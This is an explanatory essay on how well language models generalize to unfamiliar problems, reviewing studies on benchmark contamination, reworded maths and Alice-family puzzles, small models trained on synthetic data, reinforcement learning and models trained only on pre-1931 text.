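GSM8K is a widely used test of primary-school mathematics word problems. Its questions and answers have been online since 2021, so a model may score well partly because it saw them in training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The best commercial models did about equally well on both sets, so having seen the questions can't have been the main reason for their high scores.

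Later that year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 tests of 100 questions. Most models scored lower on average than on the original questions, and a single model's scores varied noticeably from one test to another.

A second experiment added remarks to word problems that didn't affect the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Additions like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and the reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 percentage points. These drops are large enough to be hard to dismiss, although pupils might make the same mistake, because they also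 learn that every number in a word problem is usually there for a reason.

The smaller drops from new names and numbers are much less secure. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the variation between the 50 tests was what one should expect from chance. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

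or 3 points. Across 50 tests, scores from about 84 to 96% would then be unremarkable, even if the new names and numbers made no difference at all. The score on the 100 original questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so an average drop of 2 or 3 points says little about any single model. The new numbers could also be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder. That most models got worse rather than better does suggest a real effect, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would appear to decline.

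### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of equivalent problems, uses a much simpler question: if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues call this the Alice in Wonderland problem and wrote four versions of it with different numbers.

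Most models released up to mid-2024 did very badly. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Nearly all the others scored well below 40%, and many never answered correctly. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. With 60 attempts at each version, chance can't explain the difference.

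To find out which part of the problem caused the errors, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question. The models could correctly give the number of brothers Alice's sister has, the number of siblings Alice has and the total number of girls. The question about the total number of girls has the same answer as the original question and also requires counting Alice. So the models could read the numbers, add them and work out that Alice is a girl, but they often failed to combine these steps when the question was about her brother.

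The four versions differ in wording as well as numbers, although Nezhurina and colleagues describe them as differing only in numbers. Two mention the brothers first, and the other two mention the sisters first. GPT-4 did best on a version with the brothers first and worst on one with the sisters first, so the order may matter as much as the numbers. Either change would hardly trouble a person. But four versions are too few to tell what caused the differences in GPT-4's performance, and Nezhurina and colleagues list the lack of variety as a key limitation.

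Contamination may have affected even this problem. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, solved all four versions almost perfectly. It also succeeded when they replaced Alice with Bob. But its accuracy collapsed on a similar problem that they had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers and the question is how many brothers Alice has. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, its accuracy rose from around zero to nearly perfect on the original but stayed poor on the similar one. This shows that training on the problem would produce the pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's training data contained the problem.

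To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues mainly used versions of the problem that were less likely to be in the training data. One version replaces the brothers and sisters with friends. The table compares average scores on this problem with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
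| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 95% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did far better than conventional ones, and even the largest conventional models averaged below 20% on this version and two harder ones. But most reasoning models' accuracy still varied from high to low across equivalent versions. The last model in the table solved 94% of the competition problems but almost never solved the problem about Alice's friends. The difficulty of the reasoning does not easily explain that gap.

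Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% and varied little, although nobody outside the company can rule out contamination. On a harder version about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% with one number and above 80% with another. This is a cleaner test than the original because only that number changed. But the evidence is weaker, because with 30 attempts per version, the minimum in the study, the margin of error on such a difference is more than 20 points.

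### Grammar as a clue to the subject

Changes in wording can also show what a model has learned besides meaning. If questions about countries often have the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", a model may learn to treat that sequence as a sign that the answer is a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the sequence but means nothing.

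They tested the idea by further training OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 statements about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. Afterwards, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the statements correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in the pattern of a different subject. When they replaced words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, even though the statements now meant something else. With random words in the same pattern, it gave that answer only 13% of the time, so grammar alone was rarely enough.

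The drop from 94 to 40% probably overstates the problem. To keep the wording from revealing the subject, Shaib and colleagues made every statement vague, like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which could end with "France", but also with "Europe" or "the Seine". In this training set, the grammar was almost the only clue to which kind of answer was right, and the model learned to use it. Changing the grammar removed that clue. A rewording with the same meaning is a fairer test, and on that test the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 94 to 84% within the same subject.

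The effect is less consistent in models without this special training. On a test of whether short messages sound positive or negative, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% with synonyms in the task's usual pattern and 48% in the pattern of another task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2 fell from 61% to 46%, while Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues want to study reasoning models next (Zewe, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*).

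### Questions with words missing

Some people write to chatbots in clipped language to save money, since companies charge by the token. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy. A program shortened the questions at four levels. The first level removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and words like "can" and "should". The second kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, the third kept only nouns and numbers, and the fourth kept only the first 15 of those nouns and numbers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

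| Model | Full question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 83% | 42% | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 74% | 22% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77% | 47% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

Most of this steep drop in performance can't be due to unfamiliar wording. Without verbs, "Tom bought 3 apples" and "Tom ate 3 apples" both become "Tom 3 apples", and no reader could tell whether to add or subtract. Even at the first level, "the price rose to 5 dollars" and "the price rose by 5 dollars" become the same. The answer's length limit also shrank with the question, from 400 tokens to 20 at the last level, which leaves hardly any room to work out a sum.

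Only the first level therefore gives much evidence about style, and there the better model lost 8 points and the weakest lost 31. The paper lists "GPT-5.4" as an August 2025 release of GPT-5, so this result may come from an older model than the name suggests. The study's method of extracting answers can also distort the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22% on the full GSM8K questions with a plain prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the answer on a separate line. A modern model can solve far more than 22% of these primary-school problems, so the program that read its answers must have missed many correct ones.

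A side finding suggests that models do extra work to make up for missing words. At the first level, which left out the small words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received about 16 fewer tokens per question but wrote about 13 more. Output costs several times as much as input, so its answers became about 5% more expensive.

### Examples that differ from the test

A prompt can also contain worked examples that don't resemble the question that follows. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested this with nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. He gave four models from 2023 and 2024 up to 100 examples. The rule stayed the same in the test items, but a program generated them with increasingly different probabilities, so the strings or mazes looked less and less like the examples.

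More examples helped a lot, and average accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100. With that many, the instructions hardly mattered. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy was close to its level with a proper description, so the models must have inferred the task from the examples. One would expect this from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which each further example adds evidence while the instruction counts only once.

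Accuracy fell only slightly as the test items became less like the examples. The drop was more than twice as steep as average when the models used a chain of thought, and GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the four models. When a model writes out a method copied from the examples, some of the steps may work only on similar items.

The small average drop offers only limited reassurance, because a model that does little better than guess has almost no accuracy to lose. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers, and with an ordinary description of the task the models averaged only about 50 to 60% over everything de Wynter tried. They nearly solved one task, finding a fixed pattern in a string, with an average of 94%. The highest possible score was 95%, because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items to catch memorized answers. But the models reached only 61% at recognizing a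 reversed string, even with the best prompt. He left out reasoning models, and expects them to do better but to remain sensitive to unusual test items.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models longer and longer versions of a few well-known puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but none beyond a certain size. As the stacks approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

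Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the study counted every failure to solve those versions against the models. This objection is plainly right, and the results for those sizes are worthless.

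Lawsen also objected that the models reached their output limit. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and listing them at ten tokens per move would take about 330,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one. The output limit explains the failures on the largest stacks but not those on smaller ones. The models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit.

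But a small, constant error rate could explain a failure at ten discs without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong and never corrects itself will finish eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs 2% of the time. A slightly higher error rate moves the collapse to smaller stacks. The puzzle therefore mostly measures whether a model can carry out a simple procedure for a very long time without a mistake. Nezhurina and colleagues make the related criticism that the Apple study changes difficulty and length together, while the Alice problem keeps both the same.

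The Apple paper also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few river crossings of that size. Neither of Lawsen's objections applies here, since three pairs can cross and 11 moves fit easily into an answer. But the river crossing may just be harder despite taking fewer moves, because it requires some searching, while a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

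### What the objections leave standing

The best-supported drops are GPT-4's on shuffled alphabets without code and on the different versions of the Alice problem. They are too large to be noise, and the control questions rule out the simplest explanations. They support the coverage version of the dependence claim for models of that period, which could often carry out a method in the form people usually write it but not in an equivalent form. They are much weaker evidence for the limit version, because the same models did better than chance on most changed tasks, and code execution or training in reasoning recovered much of the lost performance.

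There is far less evidence about newer models. The newest OpenAI model in the Alice study is o3-mini, from January 2025, and it was already one of the steadiest. Researchers wouldn't learn much from repeating the old tests on the models of late 2026, because the Alice problem, the shuffled alphabets and the kiwi problem have been online for years. They would need new variants that developers can't have trained on, and many more than four per problem.

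## Small models trained on data the researchers built

Outsiders can't tell whether o3-mini did well on the Alice problem because OpenAI had trained it on similar ones. Researchers can avoid this doubt by creating all the training data themselves and training a small model on nothing else. They then know exactly what is in the training data and can rule out contamination. They can also control how much the test problems differ from that data. For example, they can leave out one kind of problem, or let it make up 0.1% or 1% of the data, and train a fresh model each time. But these models are tiny and trained on only one narrow kind of data, so it is unclear how much they have in common with GPT or Claude.

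### Two operations on a string of letters

The bleakest results come from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Their data consist of short strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. In a typical problem, "APPL F1 F2", F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 then turns NCCY into CCYN. The models had to write the intermediate string, here NCCY, before the answer, as a very short chain of thought.

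Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on such problems. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The table shows how often the models got both the intermediate string and the answer right.

| Test problems | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
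| New pair of practised operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation never practised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither operation practised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, often because they still produced four letters. The fine-tuned models, which were trained on two operations at a time, scored between 0 and 0.3% on one or three. Changes in format lowered accuracy more gradually. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt at a rate of 5%, Llama scored 32% and Qwen 10%. At a rate of 30%, both scored close to zero.

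Some of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning. The tag "F2" doesn't describe its operation, so neither a model nor a person could infer that it moves a letter without first seeing examples. Replacing a letter in the string also changes the problem. The new pairs are a fairer test, because the model was trained on both operations and only has to combine them in a new way.

The errors on new pairs show what the models had learned instead. The researchers asked a model that had practised only F1 followed by F2 to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2, moving the U to the end and answering HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because shifting a letter by 13 twice gives the original letter. When they asked for F2 and then F1, the model's answers were all correct but its intermediate strings were all wrong. It was still doing F1 first, which gives the same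 result with these two operations, so the answers alone would have suggested that it generalized perfectly.

Even the 0.01% in the table is probably a coincidence. Both operations turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that uses the wrong one still gets the right answer. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

But little in the training data favoured the general rule over a shortcut. Suppose a model is trained on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, then tested on F2 F2. In training, an F2 in first place was always followed by F1, so the habit "after F2, do F1" fits the data as well as the rule "do the operation named by the next tag". With a hundred operations and most of their pairs in the training data, no such habit would work, because each operation would be followed by many different ones. The experiment is good evidence that a network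 may learn a shortcut when it fits the training data, but weaker evidence that networks can't learn the general rule.

Zhao and colleagues also repaired some of the failures by fine-tuning. For unseen operations, accuracy rose quickly even when the missing kind of problem made up only 0.015% of the data. For unseen strings, accuracy recovered when the added strings differed from the test strings by one or two edits, but hardly at all when they differed by three. The researchers regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar inputs. Still, a model that needs so few examples of a new operation must be reusing much of what it has already learned.

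They support their argument with a theorem much like the one about the spam filter. If the error measure can never exceed B, then, leaving out a correction for limited samples,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta,$$

where R is the average error and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. When training never produces any of the test problems, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B and rules nothing out.

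### Choosing among known kinds of function

Worked examples in a prompt give a model more information than an unexplained tag. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studied in-context learning from such examples, using numbers instead of text. Each prompt listed inputs and the values of a hidden function, and a transformer with 9.5 million parameters had to predict the value for the next input. It trained on about a billion of these prompts, with functions from a few families, such as straight lines and waves.

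The model was very good at identifying which family a function came from. In one experiment, half the training functions were weighted sums of 20 numbers, and the other half used only 2 of the 20. The model predicted each kind about as well as a model trained only on that kind.

A model trained on two families of functions, lines and waves, predicted each well but did badly on blends of them. An equal blend of the line 2x and the wave cos(2πx), for example, is x + ½cos(2πx), which equals 0.5 at x = 0, 0 at x = ½ and 1.5 at x = 1. The model's predictions for such blends were erratic, and were reasonable only when the blend was nearly a pure line or a pure wave.

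The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts this result, since blends had no weight in the prior. The experiment suggests that networks that have learned two functions don't automatically add them together.

Yadlowsky and colleagues drew the waves' frequencies at random around an average of 1, so only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still did well on fairly rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones.

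### Prompts that break a rule

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, found a more encouraging result with prompts that could never occur in the training data. They used artificial languages defined by two rules. In one, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in aabb. The prompt bbaab breaks the rule about order, and no continuation can fix that. But a model can still obey the rule about equal numbers by adding one a, which makes three of each.

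In the training data, the two rules always hold together, so the data don't determine what a model should do when one of them is broken. Transformers still balanced the letters in 66% of cases and LSTMs in 38%, compared with 15% for random guessing. In a language of nested brackets, transformers followed the unbroken rule 98% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These figures are somewhat high because Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy each model reached during training.

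Transformers did much worse in a language where some b's come first and an even number of a's follows. They produced an even number of a's only 16% of the time on ordinary prompts and 7% on prompts that broke the rule about order, although guessing would give 50%. LSTMs scored 100% on both. The transformers had never learned the rule about even numbers, and their failure has more to do with a known weakness at telling odd from even than with unfamiliar prompts.

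In both these results and the letter puzzles, several rules fit the data, so something other than the data determines which one the network learns. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this factor is simplicity. Their transformer first learned to put the a's before the b's, and only later learned to produce equal numbers of each. If networks tend to learn simple rules, they will generalize well when the right rule is simpler than the shortcuts. In the letter puzzles, "after F2, do F1" is about as simple as the right rule, so the models' failure is not surprising.

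### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

All these models learned by imitating correct text. In post-training, developers also reward a model's own successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. Researchers dispute whether this gives large models new abilities, partly because nobody outside the companies can check what the models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling every stage of training for models with 100 million parameters.

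The researchers generated word problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. For example, if a zoo has four lions and three more bears than lions, finding the total number of animals takes two operations, 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 + 7 = 11. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, and also measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in 128 tries. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent, the model should solve more problems on the first try but no more within 128 tries.

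That is what happened on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On harder ones, the best of 128 attempts improved by up to 42%, but only if the practice problems were of the right difficulty. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked because the model could already solve them occasionally, and it also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. Practising on problems with 17 to 20 operations from the start worked much less well, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

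Zhang and colleagues tested how much exposure to a new setting models need in pretraining before they can apply their skills there. They wrote the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. The pretraining data included easy and hard problems in the first setting, but any problems in the second were of the easiest kind, with two operations. The researchers varied the second setting's share of this data, then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.

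This supports a weak form of the coverage claim. The models needed to have seen the basics of a subject but not its difficult problems. The study used one size of corpus and one size of model, so it can't show whether the 1% threshold depends on a subject's share of the corpus or on its number of tokens. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion. Many obscure subjects might pass a threshold of 100 million tokens, but very few would make up 1% of a large model's training data.

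Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage in which a model imitates solutions to problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. With the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training gives the model its first few successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

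### Combining skills that a model already has

Reinforcement learning also changes the result on the letter puzzles. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar task, in which a model predicts what a function does to a string. The model first learned each function separately. After reinforcement learning, it could apply pairs of functions it had never seen together, and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce any of these abilities.

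To learn to combine skills, models need some practice problems that combine them. Yuan and colleagues write in a post about their work that a model which practised only single functions got better at those but still couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on single operations didn't reliably help with combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks usually improved performance on both kinds. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) left one operation out of reinforcement learning and then tried to repair the gap. Examples of the operation alone didn't help, but examples that combined it with others did. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on separate skills after practising them, yet struggled with problems that needed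 two at once.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was trained to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a box. The training covered six skills separately, including gravity and a moving box. Before training, the model almost never solved problems that combined two of these skills, and afterwards it solved 60–70% of the unseen combinations. This may be because code for gravity and code for a moving box can be put in the same program without interfering much. The model still solved almost no problems with a very different kind of motion, such as special repeating paths.

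*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for most of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces, and a model that can do every step of a problem may still almost never produce a complete solution. If training uses 1,000 problems with eight attempts at each, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five will solve 83% of the problems at least once per pass through the set. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 100,000 will get a single success about every 12 or 13 passes, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some could reliably do every step but didn't improve at all, because they never produced a full solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start improving.

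The methods a model develops can be new to it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer on rules for shortening strings. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the model was trained only on single steps like these. The test problems were too long to solve step by step within the 256-token limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

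Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in up to 1,024 tries each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could solve problems of the hardest kinds within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every shortcut, and most were valid. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well, because an attempt can succeed by luck despite an invalid step, which the model then copies. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that often appear in failed attempts.

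In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to solve arithmetic problems in an invented notation by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50–60% on longer problems. A model taught both started no better, but it learned during reinforcement learning which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the string experiment began to spread only after about 5,000. The arithmetic runs may have been too short for new methods to emerge, although steps aren't strictly comparable between the two studies. The task also didn't force the model to look for a third method.

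Models that can combine skills don't do so equally well in every case. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and find solutions of unseen forms, but it remained weak at certain deeply nested forms.

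### Whether small models tell us anything about large ones

The main objection to all this work is that a model trained on only two operations, or only on lines and waves, has almost nothing in common with one trained on a large part of the internet. A model trained on narrow data can succeed with habits that work only on that data. A large language model has been trained on thousands of procedures in all sorts of orders, and the only habit that works across most of them is following the instructions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness and variety of natural language.

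They answer part of the objection by varying model size. Their largest model had nearly 50,000 times as many parameters as their smallest and failed in the same way, though larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover. But none of the models trained on more than three operations, so the results show that a bigger model doesn't make up for very narrow data, but not what happens when the data are broad. Size did help Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers, which were clearly better at choosing between families of functions with 9.5 million parameters than with 200,000. The researchers leave open whether any of this carries over to language. They tried to train a version that read the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but it hardly learned anything.

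The results for Llama and Qwen may be weaker evidence than they seem. Both models were pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text, but fine-tuning may have overridden everything they had learned about following instructions. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in a single rigid format. The prompts also never explained the tags, whereas o3-mini could decode even rare shifts when the prompt stated the shift in plain English.

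A 2023 experiment by Allan Raventós and colleagues showed directly that more varied training data can make a model succeed on new problems where it would otherwise fail, without any change to its design. They trained small transformers to fit linear formulas from examples in the prompt, and varied how many different formulas appeared in training. With few, the models behaved as if no other formulas existed. Above a certain number, they could fit unseen formulas about as well as a standard statistical method. The unseen formulas were also linear, so this task was much easier than blending lines with waves.

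Some of the positive results also hold in larger models. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. Reinforcement learning again produced valid shortcuts that the original model rarely found in 1,024 tries. The trained model could use these shortcuts with new variables and in one type of circuit that had never required them in training. Kong and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later versions recombined familiar steps more often.

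Small models are therefore more useful for finding out what can cause a failure than for predicting how often large models will fail. The 0.01% on new pairs of operations was measured on models that knew two or three operations. A follow-up experiment could keep the model the same size, raise the number of operations from two to two hundred, and check whether the model solves the pairs that the researchers left out of training.

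## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

Developers can control what a model learns from, without making its training data so narrow, by training it only on text from before a chosen date. This text is as varied as other human writing, but it leaves out everything people discovered or did later. If the training text stops in 1930, a question about nuclear fission, which physicists discovered in 1938, is guaranteed to be out-of-distribution. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because it doesn't reliably remove the model's later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

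Researchers have built many such models, often to study forecasting, because a model trained on news of a financial crash can't show whether anyone could have predicted it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on old Polish texts, lists several families of English models. These include TiMaGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and the much larger Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

### talkie and its modern twin

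Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the best-known historical model, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin model, with the same design and amount of computing, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

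On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Many questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the knowledge gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. These skills evidently don't depend on web text in particular, though talkie still learned them from human writing. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the knowledge gap comes from scanning errors and the subjects old documents cover.

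They also measured talkie's prediction error, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But later events might be harder to predict whatever text a model is trained on, and the published chart has no modern model for comparison.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025 and measured each model's surprisal, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. Between events before a model's cutoff and events after it, average surprisal rose from 1.24 to 1.60 bits per byte for TypewriterLM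 and from 1.14 to 1.61 for talkie. For a description of 100 characters, talkie's increase is about 47 bits, equivalent to the outcome of 47 coin tosses. Surprisal stayed roughly flat across the three centuries for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, so later events are not harder to predict in general.

### Surprise follows the sources, not the calendar

The historical models' predictions began to worsen on text from slightly before their cutoffs. An experiment in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) suggests why. Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 classical Chinese books, selected to stop at 1840, and tested it on the annals of a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals narrate events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Because all the test passages come from one work, their style varies much less than that of texts from different centuries.

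Liu divided the model's surprise at passages about each period by a modern model's surprise at the same passages. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. When he compared other modern models in the same way, the difference was about 1% or less. The model's ratio rose gradually, with no jump at 1840, from 0.88 in the 1770s to 1.04 in the 1820s, 1.20 in the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the range.

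The court chronicles that make up most of the model's Qing material end in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. Liu therefore trained smaller models with and without the later court records. Adding the records cut the increase in surprise after 1840 from 33% to 16%, and the two models' results began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start. This is good evidence for the coverage version of the dependence claim, at least for predicting text. Performance on a decade depended on how much the training data contained about it, and the cutoff date mattered only because it affected that amount.

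### Writing Python from a library that ends in 1930

Levine and colleagues tested problem solving, as distinct from predicting descriptions of events, with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The exercises are in Python, which first appeared in 1991. The researchers compared pairs of models of the same design, one trained on old text and the other on web text, at increasing amounts of training.

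Each prompt began with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by an exercise that named a new function and described what it should do. The model had 100 attempts to write the code for each exercise, and one correct attempt was enough. This standard is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will solve an exercise 63% of the time.

The models trained on old text were far worse at writing programs than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with more training. All their correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to code in the prompt.

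The most interesting success was talkie's solution to an exercise on shift ciphers. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and talkie had to write the decoding function. The encoding function numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, takes the remainder after division by 26 and turns the result back into a letter. For example, y is 24, and adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, the number for d. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives −2, which Python's remainder operation turns back into 24, the number for y. The decoding function therefore only needs a minus sign in place of the plus sign, and talkie made that change and no other.

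Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but luck is hard to rule out with 100 attempts. A model that usually copied the line unchanged and swapped that sign in only 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of solving the exercise at least once. It would help to know how often talkie made this edit compared with useless ones, such as changing the 5 to a 6.

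The result counts against a very strict version of the claim that models are limited by the human writing they were trained on, because nothing in talkie's training text described Python. But the prompt did contain Python, and the models never got far beyond what was in it. This fits the earlier finding that models learn a task from examples most easily when it resembles something they already do, such as copying a text with a small change.

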